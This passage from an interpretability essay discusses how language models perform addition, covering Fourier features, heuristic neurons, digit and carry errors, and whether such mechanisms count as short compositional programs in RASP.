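*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models represent numbers with Fourier components, which repeat at regular intervals like the angles in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. According to *Close enough?* (2026), earlier work found that models place numbers on a helix and combine the helices for two numbers into one for their sum. Because rotation also appears in language models, it seems less likely to be an explanation that fits only Nanda and colleagues' network.

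These accounts may overlap more than their labels suggest. The same neuron that favours answers ending in 8 can be described as a heuristic, as part of a units-digit circuit or as a wave with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept the findings on Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, warns that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

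Errors on longer sums give some support to the idea that language models add digit by digit. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found two kinds of mistake in leading models of 2025: misaligning the digits of the two numbers, and carrying wrongly when a column adds up to 9 or 10. Together they made up 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying mistakes looked largely independent of each other. If they are independent, a model that gets each of these carries wrong 1% of the time will get all of them right in 82% of sums with 20 such carries. Aligning digits and handling carries are also the two steps that make addition difficult in RASP-L.

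Other failures fit that procedure less well. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. A general addition program should give the same answer to both. All this evidence concerns behaviour, and different models may well use different methods.

### Whether a bag of heuristics is a composition

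The bag of heuristics is easy to express in RASP. Attention copies the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and an elementwise operation returns the answer. But a memorized table of every sum could be written the same way, so we learn almost nothing about how the model does arithmetic from the fact that RASP can express it.

The stricter definition also requires the program to be short, and a list of about 3,200 neurons for each operator, roughly 45% of them important only for that operator, is not short. Grouping the neurons by type gives a much shorter description, in which the model detects ranges, remainders and similar patterns, then adds up the support for each answer. These are familiar operations, so the mechanism is a composition in a loose sense. However, this description doesn't predict which problems the model gets wrong, because that depends on how reliably individual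 neurons respond and how strongly they support the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but slightly less total support for the correct answer.

The heuristics also combine differently from the steps of the induction program, where the second step depends on the first. Most of the arithmetic neurons contribute in parallel, so the model can lose some and still answer correctly. However, neurons that respond to only one of the numbers often pass information to later layers. The sorting code that Friedman and colleagues extracted from a Transformer Program similarly adds together many weak clues.

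If the digit circuits are confirmed, they could bring arithmetic closer to meeting the strict definition. A researcher would have to show that the circuit for one digit passes a carry to the circuit for the next digit, that changing this carry changes the next digit by one, and that the same circuits work on sums of different lengths. Finding separate groups of neurons for separate digits is not enough, since each group could still be a bag of heuristics.
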